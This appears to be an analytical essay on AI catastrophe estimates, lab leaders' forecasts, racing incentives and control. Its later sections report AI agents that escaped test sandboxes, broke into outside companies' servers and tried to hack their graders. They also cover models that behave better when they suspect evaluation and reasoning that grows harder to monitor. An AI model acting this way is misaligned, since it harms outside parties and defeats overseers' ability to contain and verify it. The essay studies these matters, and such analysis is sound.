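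The institute now runs a regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Of the 277 experts who answered one set of questions in 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate medians for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

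| Group | When | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment; no date | 5% |
| 30 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | Same | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | Same | 10% |
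| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

For extinction alone, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.4%. Individual estimates varied very widely. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero.

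The safety leaders' 25% comes from people who attended a summit on existential risk, so most had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to. Attendance alone can select for high estimates. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60%, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

### Forecasters who expected slower progress

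The older forecasts come from people who underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the tournament's experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did so in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. The superforecasters, who gave lower odds of catastrophe than the experts, also underestimated progress by more.

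LEAP's experts have had a similar problem over a much shorter period. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would take. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

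The LEAP experts link the danger of AI to the speed of its progress, although someone can be wrong about speed and still be right about danger. If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities, an expert who gave the rapid world a 20% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%). If recent progress persuaded that expert to give the rapid world an 80% chance instead, the risk would rise to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who accept this link should therefore have raised their estimates since 2022, and any who haven't need a reason.

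It is less clear how likely the panel considers rapid progress, because panellists were asked to predict one another's views. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the institute later corrected its report to say this. Gizmodo had reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

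The same beliefs can produce different values of p(doom), depending on whether the term means takeover or extinction. In a comment on the survey of safety leaders, one researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would kill about half of living people on average and has about a 25% chance of ending in human extinction. The first researcher could therefore answer 35% if asked about takeover and about 9% if asked about extinction. If Hubinger held the same view of what follows a takeover, his 10% chance of extinction would imply a 40% chance of losing control within a decade, and he would be far more worried than Amodei sounds.

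The word "catastrophe" covers an even wider range of outcomes. Experts in a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, reported by Axios, gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The LEAP experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These groups may not disagree much, because a disaster can be catastrophic without killing hundreds of millions of people.

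People often drop the time limit when they repeat a probability. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030". A 10% risk per decade would reach about 54% by 2100 if it stayed constant, though the danger may well be concentrated in the years around when superintelligence arrives.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, would put the risk over that decade at 10%. The payoff formula requires the 20%, because c and r describe what happens once somebody has built superintelligence. Williams gave his 70% on a different condition, that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he could expect much better odds overall if he thinks governments will act.

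The most important difference for a lab leader is between the risk from anybody's AI and the risk from their own. Suppose a leader gives their company a one-in-four chance of being first, and puts the risk of losing control at 5% if it is and at 25% if a rival is. The overall risk is

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%

The leader's own company accounts for only 1.25 of those 20 percentage points. With the values used earlier, this leader should race, because racing scores 74.4 and abstaining scores 72. A leader who thinks every company has a 20% risk would give an interviewer the same figure but should abstain.

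Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of reasoning much like the first of these leaders. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports his charge that Anthropic races because it believes itself the only responsible lab. In his June interview, Amodei argued that Anthropic's actions lower the chance of collapse more than they raise it. In the model, a company's entry into the race lowers the overall risk only if

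w(c − r) > d

where w is the company's chance of being first and d is the extra care that rivals would take if it stayed out. For the leader with the 5% and 25% estimates, both sides equal 0.05. The company's entry therefore makes the world no safer, and the leader races only because they would rather win than see a rival win. Amodei's argument needs a wider gap between c and r, a smaller d or some other benefit. He thinks there is one, because a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards its own safety practices.

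### Whether the leaders' numbers are too low or too high

Amodei's lowest figure is twice the median AI researcher's 5%, and Musk's 20% is about ten times the superforecasters' figure, though for a different event. These figures are evidence against the simplest charge of overconfidence, that leaders build superintelligence because they haven't noticed it is dangerous.

The contrast is weak evidence about the leaders as a group. Altman's "very low" is not clearly above anyone's median, and several other people who direct the race have no number in the table. The contrast also shrinks with the mean of the 2023 survey, 16.2%, which falls inside Amodei's range. Most importantly, a leader can be pessimistic about the industry and still be too confident about their own company, as may be the case with the 5% and 25% estimates.

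Amodei gave the same range in June 2026 as in 2025 or earlier, although Axios describes the intervening year as one of breathtaking leaps in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or the range may be more of a settled impression than an estimate he revises as evidence arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares think numbers like Amodei's are far too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. If c and r are both really 0.05, racing is worth less than 5 on the scale used earlier. A leader who believed c was 0.8 and r was 0.6 would value it at 60.5, about thirteen times its real value. The physicist Max Tegmark told TIME that some lab leaders may be "falling prey to wishful thinking" about control.

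Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence supports this side. If the company that advertises its caution most doesn't know how to keep control, a leader who puts survival at 75–90% has to be counting on something else, perhaps that superintelligence takes longer than expected, somebody finds a method in time, governments step in, or alignment turns out to be easier than it looks. Some LEAP forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That expectation is reasonable if control fails gradually and visibly, but offers little reassurance if an AI hides its intentions until nobody can stop it.

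However, the lack of a plan isn't enough to support the 95% figure, which also requires confidence that every one of those escape routes will fail. That confidence is hard to justify for a technology nobody has seen. The critics therefore make a good case that the leaders' figures lack support, but a weaker case for their own figures.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the leaders exaggerate both the danger and the benefits. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, that many key innovations are missing, and that making language models bigger won't supply them. He sees the idea that models will find these innovations by improving themselves as an old futurist story that lets people skip the technical details. He still thinks belief in superintelligence does harm. In his view, OpenAI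 ran reckless experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in because it saw a hacking test as a milestone toward superintelligence.

If Newport is right, the leaders' mistake is instead to think that any company has a real chance of benefiting from superintelligence. The money they spend pursuing it would be wasted except where it produces useful products. They could also have overestimated the risk of extinction while underestimating the damage that carelessness does in the meantime.

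Recent progress makes Newport's main claim hard to accept. One reader replied that frontier models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. That same month, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Neither result is superintelligence, and Newport could still be right that some essential ability is missing. But people who expected AI to stall have repeatedly been wrong, and he doesn't describe the missing innovations precisely enough for anyone to check whether the labs have found them. His point about recklessness is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible.

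A leader may also state the risk accurately and not be deterred by it. Axios reported that after releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who wants that is accepting a danger for the sake of the experience, so correcting the 20% estimate might not change their mind.

### Reasons to shade the number

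Leaders have reasons to exaggerate the danger, which is the basis of the doom-marketing charge against Anthropic. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share sale that Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion. Amodei rejects the charge in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), where he answers critics such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, by describing his own warnings as a call for society to respond. Hubinger's statement would also have been an odd way to advertise, since few customers or investors want to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its future products.

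Lab leaders also have reasons to understate the odds. High odds of disaster invite regulation and may frighten off customers, staff and investors. Amodei told CBS News that September, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Altman called the odds "very low" while in Washington to meet lawmakers and officials about AI policy. Six weeks later he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that an OpenAI share sale would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns. His two statements are compatible but give very different impressions of how worried he is.

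These incentives push stated estimates of overall p(doom) both up and down, so it is hard to say whether they make the published figures too high or too low. But they push the gap between c and r in only one direction, because whatever overall risk a company states, it gains by persuading regulators, recruits and investors that AI is dangerous in other hands and safer in its own. A leader's claim to be safer than rivals therefore deserves more suspicion than the same leader's estimate of the overall danger.

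## What developers predicted about progress and control, and what happened

Nobody can yet check a developer's estimate of c, its chance of keeping control if it is first to superintelligence. But people can check developers' predictions about how fast AI would improve and whether particular safeguards would work. Developers predicted some advances too early and others too late. Their plans and safeguards for control have mostly fallen short of what they hoped, although developers seldom attached a date or a probability to those hopes.

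### Musk's dates and AI-written code

Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted dates for smarter-than-human AI that were too early. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Both dates passed without such an AI. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that its models still lagged well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. At Davos in January 2026, Musk moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

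Amodei's best-known forecast is about programming. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, that he expected a world in three to six months "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, AI might be writing essentially all of it (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

The six-month forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole. When the six months ended, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are far below the forecast.

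Later in 2025, Amodei maintained that he had been right about his own company, saying the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and several companies it works with (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* casts doubt on that claim. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026).

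Anthropic published a more modest figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. "More than 80%" could include 90%, and there are different ways to count AI-written code. But that figure came eight months after the deadline, so it gives little support to the claim that AI was writing 90% in 2025. It does support the direction of Amodei's forecast, because Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

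Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year later. Its author had expected the forecast to look laughable, but concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new code by then. But much of that code was for software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of extra software, AI is writing 90% of the code without having replaced any of theirs. A forecast can therefore be literally true and still mislead people about what has changed.

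### Powerful AI and the research intern

Amodei also wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At CFR he was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any job a person can do remotely, including tasks that take months. The same month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By January 2026, Amodei strongly believed they were a year or two away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

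These forecasts are still open, but AI has already met part of the description. An unreleased OpenAI model has produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, which is work for a genius. The proof also bears out Altman's forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. It is less clear that AI can handle a whole remote job for months without help.

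In autumn 2025, Altman said OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached the first goal on time, based on its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

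The forecast seems to have been about right, though OpenAI assessed its own performance and its data leave some room for doubt. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, even though those tasks are shorter than "a few days". But human interns need help too, and OpenAI could have left that figure out if it only wanted to look good.

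OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run all day and produce little. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreads it as more than three days of research output for each human day. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as such numbers.

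In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
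| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human this year, or next year at the latest | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed across the industry, doubtful at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Doubtful; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
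| Amodei, March 2025 | Nobel-level models in many fields in two to four years (70–80% confident) | March 2029 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights, probably in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An "intern-level research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
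| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated AI researcher | 2028, now March 2028 | Open |
| Clark, May 2026 | A model fully trains its successor (over 60% likely) | End of 2028 | Open |

### Too early in public, too slow in private

Six of these forecasts have reached their deadlines or come true. Two were right, and the other four were too early or probably too early, which might suggest that developers exaggerate how fast AI will improve.

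Anthropic's leaders, however, have at times said that AI progressed faster than they expected. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, recalled that the team believed every year that the pace couldn't continue, and every year it did, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says the exponential continues until it doesn't*. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that progress had roughly matched his expectations, according to SmarterX. But in September he said he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress", according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

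Amodei's own words were a little milder. In the Turkish translation in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızını kavrayamadığı itirafı*, he doubts that he had fully grasped what such fast progress would be like. In The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026), he describes progress as doubling from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last step adds 16, more than all the earlier steps together, so he could have forecast every doubling correctly and still been unprepared for the last one.

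In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. In November, an outside group said that his company, Anthropic, was developing its systems twice as fast as last year (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

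Leaders have predicted striking milestones too early, while some of their staff have underestimated progress. These errors also have different causes. Bold predictions attract attention and investment, and Musk faced few consequences when his prediction for 2025 proved wrong. Companies rarely publish their working assumptions about next year's models, but those assumptions determine how much safety work a company starts now.

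For safety, underestimating the speed of AI progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Its best model in early 2026 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. Suppose a developer needs a new safeguard before its models can handle tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours. That is 3.7 doublings away, which would take 26 months on the old trend and 15 on the new one. On the new trend, a two-year safety project would finish nine months late instead of two months early.

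The threshold in this example is invented, and faster AI could speed up safety work too. OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher will also do alignment research, but says it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. A leader who instead overestimates how fast AI will progress has safeguards ready before anyone needs them, which wastes money but reduces control very little.

### Four years to align superintelligence

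In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with a great deal of computing power. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

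Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20%.

The four years end in July 2027, so the technical goal hasn't yet failed, but OpenAI is far behind schedule. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after its target date for solving alignment. The 2023 plan needed a tool of this kind to meet that target. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

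Someone who estimated OpenAI's c in 2023 could have been right about how hard alignment is and still been too optimistic, because they expected the company to provide the computing power it had promised for safety work. An estimate of c has to account for what the developer will do when safety work and products compete for the same chips. A chief executive should be better placed than anyone to predict that, so an error about it is harder to excuse than an error about alignment.

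### Reading a model's reasoning

Pachocki says OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work has been to read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. During training, OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to judge the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from customers, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

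*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls monitoring a model's reasoning promising but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* still said that reading this reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

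Pachocki gives several reasons why the method was becoming less reliable by September 2026. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the method as substantially less effective for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

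A leader who based an estimate of c on how well the method worked in 2025 would now have to lower that estimate or find another basis for it. The method's decline wasn't a failed forecast in the usual sense, since nobody had promised that it would last. Part of the decline comes directly from the models becoming more capable, so the method may fail just when it matters most. Pachocki hopes to repair it, partly by combining it with tools that look inside the model. He also reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol, but claims like that become harder to check as monitoring gets weaker.

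### Pledges that developers rewrote

A company that makes a safety pledge implicitly predicts that it will be able to keep it. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well. Within a year, Anthropic had rewritten the most important one, which was in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI changed its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

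| Company | Earlier pledge | Later pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up | February 2026: delay development if its leaders believe that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI | December 2023: deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or below | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

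To use its new exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's new policy also promised more regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME for its report on the change that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

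Both revisions make a company's caution depend on its rivals, as one would expect if the developers are caught in a collective trap, so they are weak evidence that anyone misjudged how hard AI is to control. The developers did misjudge how well a pledge made in 2023 would survive competition. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, described earlier, predicts that companies without a comfortable lead will cut safety. An estimate of c that assumed the original pledges would hold under pressure was too high, for reasons researchers had already described.

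### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system grading them. OpenAI had relied on its research environment to contain the agents and on their training to keep them within bounds, but neither worked as needed. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that were in the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

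OpenAI's response indicates which safeguards had been too weak. While it paused some training, it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring to more of them. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas it had previously done more of its safety work later.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models they were in a simulation and assumed this itself, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had also needed the models to stop if they noticed their surroundings were real, but they discounted the evidence and carried on recklessly. A reliable barrier between the test and the internet would have prevented the harm even if the models had behaved just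 as badly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's in August. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported in September that Google's models had entered three companies' systems. Both developers presumably thought their tests could not affect outsiders, since no company would knowingly let its model break into another company's systems. That assumption proved wrong at four of the leading developers within a few months.

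ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) mentions that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so these incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary products than they might seem. The damage was small, and the companies regained control. But a developer would also have to test a superintelligence before releasing it, and an escape during testing could start a permanent loss of control. The incidents are therefore quite directly relevant to c, although the systems involved were much weaker than a superintelligence.

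Amodei told CFR that Anthropic watches how people use each model, hoping to see "some early signs" in a fifth model if the sixth might be dangerous. On that view, 2026 went roughly as hoped, because the warning came while the damage was still small. Whether that was early enough depends on how fast models improve. Amodei now worries that in six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

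### Better behaviour and suspicious models

In tests, Anthropic's newer models have since become less likely to reach outside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

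A rate of 3.1% is still high for a model that runs many times a day. If the model met 20 such situations and behaved independently in each, it would have a 47% chance of overstepping its limits at least once. Real sandboxes should be stronger than the one in the test, which would make an attempt less likely to succeed.

The model may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects this more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic admits that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

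Mythos 5.2's published rate alone can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well mainly when it suspects a test. A model that suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, and misbehaved in 2% of those and 30% of the rest, would have the same overall rate of 3.1% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%). Its behaviour outside tests might still be almost as bad as that of Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 works this way, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving any differently.

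Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Pachocki saw the same weakness in the Hugging Face agents. A large improvement on one test, even if real, should therefore raise an estimate of c for superintelligence only a little.

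### What a fair sample would look like

The predictions and incidents above are a poor sample for judging developers' calibration. People remember Musk's dates because they were bold and wrong, and The Information's F would have been less interesting as a B. Incidents are also a skewed sample, because nobody reports a test that stayed inside its sandbox. A dozen failures would mean a much lower failure rate if the four developers ran a million such tests than if they ran a hundred. Some failures also stay hidden. Kahn reports that a separate group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

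Accounts of successful predictions can be just as selective. At CFR, Amodei recalled that around 2019, he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years, models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both things happened. But when someone recalls a prediction after it has come true, we can't tell which other predictions they have forgotten or how likely they thought this one was at the time.

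Hindsight also makes past errors look more foolish than they were. A misjudgment, as defined earlier, is a belief that the available evidence did not support. In 2023 there was no good evidence about whether four years would be enough to align superintelligence, and OpenAI said that it might fail. The researchers who recommended reading models' reasoning acknowledged that the method was imperfect. Anthropic's belief that its test was cut off from the internet is a clearer case of misjudgment, because somebody could have checked the connection beforehand without resolving any deep uncertainty about the nature of AI.

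Researchers could assemble a fair sample by listing, before they look up any results, every dated prediction that the heads and safety leads of the main developers made between 2020 and 2025. Outside judges would then grade the predictions by rules fixed in advance, including what counts as "the code". The sample would still measure foresight about progress better than foresight about control, because leaders have made few checkable predictions about control.

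Developers could fill that gap by recording predictions before they test each new model and giving them to an outside auditor. They could predict how often the model will leave its sandbox and whether their monitors will notice, and state how confident they are. If a developer made 20 such predictions at 75% confidence and only ten came true, it would very probably be overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get ten or fewer right only about 1.4% of the time.

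That figure assumes the predictions are independent, but predictions about AI rarely are. Amodei's forecasts about code and about a country of geniuses, for example, depend largely on the same trend continuing. Twenty predictions about the same monitoring method could all fail at once if one new model learned to get around it. The auditor would therefore need to spread the predictions across different safeguards and several generations of models.

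## Whether the first to superintelligence takes everything

A developer that is poor at predicting control might still be right to race if it would lose everything by coming second. Winner-take-all is the assumption that the first developer to reach superintelligence gets nearly all the benefit. In the payoff formula, this means that R, the value to a leader if a rival wins and keeps control, is close to 0. With the other values used earlier, including a 60% chance that the rival keeps control, a company needs a 72% chance of control for racing to be worthwhile if R is 90, 40% if R is 50, and 8% if R is 10. A leader who wrongly believes in winner-take-all may therefore race with very weak controls.

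### A claim made to investors

Anthropic made a version of the claim in a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day.

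The pitch deck was written to sell, and its prediction gave investors a reason to hurry. The prediction is also weaker than winner-take-all, because it refers to "companies" in the plural. Three or four developers could pull ahead of everyone else and still compete fiercely with one another.

With most inventions, the first inventor did not end up with all the benefits. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of cars. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich, but Toyota and Tesla later became just as important, and the balance of power between countries stayed the same. If AI is like that, a developer two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up. The essay allows one exception, which is that AI past some threshold might improve itself so quickly that the first developer to cross it leaves everyone else behind.

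### From a lead in months to a gap in capability

The exception depends on AI doing AI research. Anthropic argues that most progress in the field comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and its models are already very good at parts of that work. In one of its tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a lead can keep growing.

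Suppose two companies improve their models at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader's AI becomes able to do the company's research, which then goes ten times as fast. The follower takes three months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace.

The trend in task length gives a rough size for that gap. At one doubling every four months, 30 months is seven and a half doublings. When the follower's AI can do a task that would take a person 12 hours, the leader's can do one that would take about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. Without the speed-up, the leader's AI could do a task of about 20 hours.

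However, the follower is still three months behind in calendar time. Once its own research speeds up tenfold, it reaches each level three months after the leader did, so the leader has three months to use any new ability before its rival has it too. If the leader stopped improving its models to work on safety, the follower would catch up in three months, not 30.

The 30-month gap also rests on generous assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

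| Assumption | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Longest task for the leader's AI when the follower's manages 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No speed-up | 3 | 20 hours |
| Research goes ten times faster | 30 | 2,200 hours |
| Ten times faster, but each month of progress takes 10% more research than the last | 15 | 150 hours |
| Ten times faster, except for a fifth of the work | 11 | 77 hours |
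| Ten times faster, but every discovery leaks after a month | 10 | 68 hours |

In the third row, researchers make the easy discoveries first, so returns diminish. But better AI may keep making research faster, and the size of the lead depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability in the first three months. After a year, the leader will be more than eight times as capable as the follower if each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, but only about one and a half times as capable if each takes 25% more.

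Computing power is the most likely reason for the exception in the fourth row. Experiments need chips, and a large training run can take months however clever the researchers are. The parts of the work that have not sped up limit the overall pace, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work takes as long as before, speeding up the rest tenfold makes research only 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI researchers could make it only five times as fast. Anthropic already has a bottleneck like this, because people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

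Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that neither the shortage of chips for experiments nor the length of training runs rules out a rapid acceleration. Better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient, so they might keep shortening both. In that case, Forethought considers it possible that the first AI able to automate AI development fully would produce dramatically better AI within months, without new chips. The main uncertainty in the example is how far algorithms could replace computing power, which determines whether research goes only 3.6 times as fast or closer to ten times.

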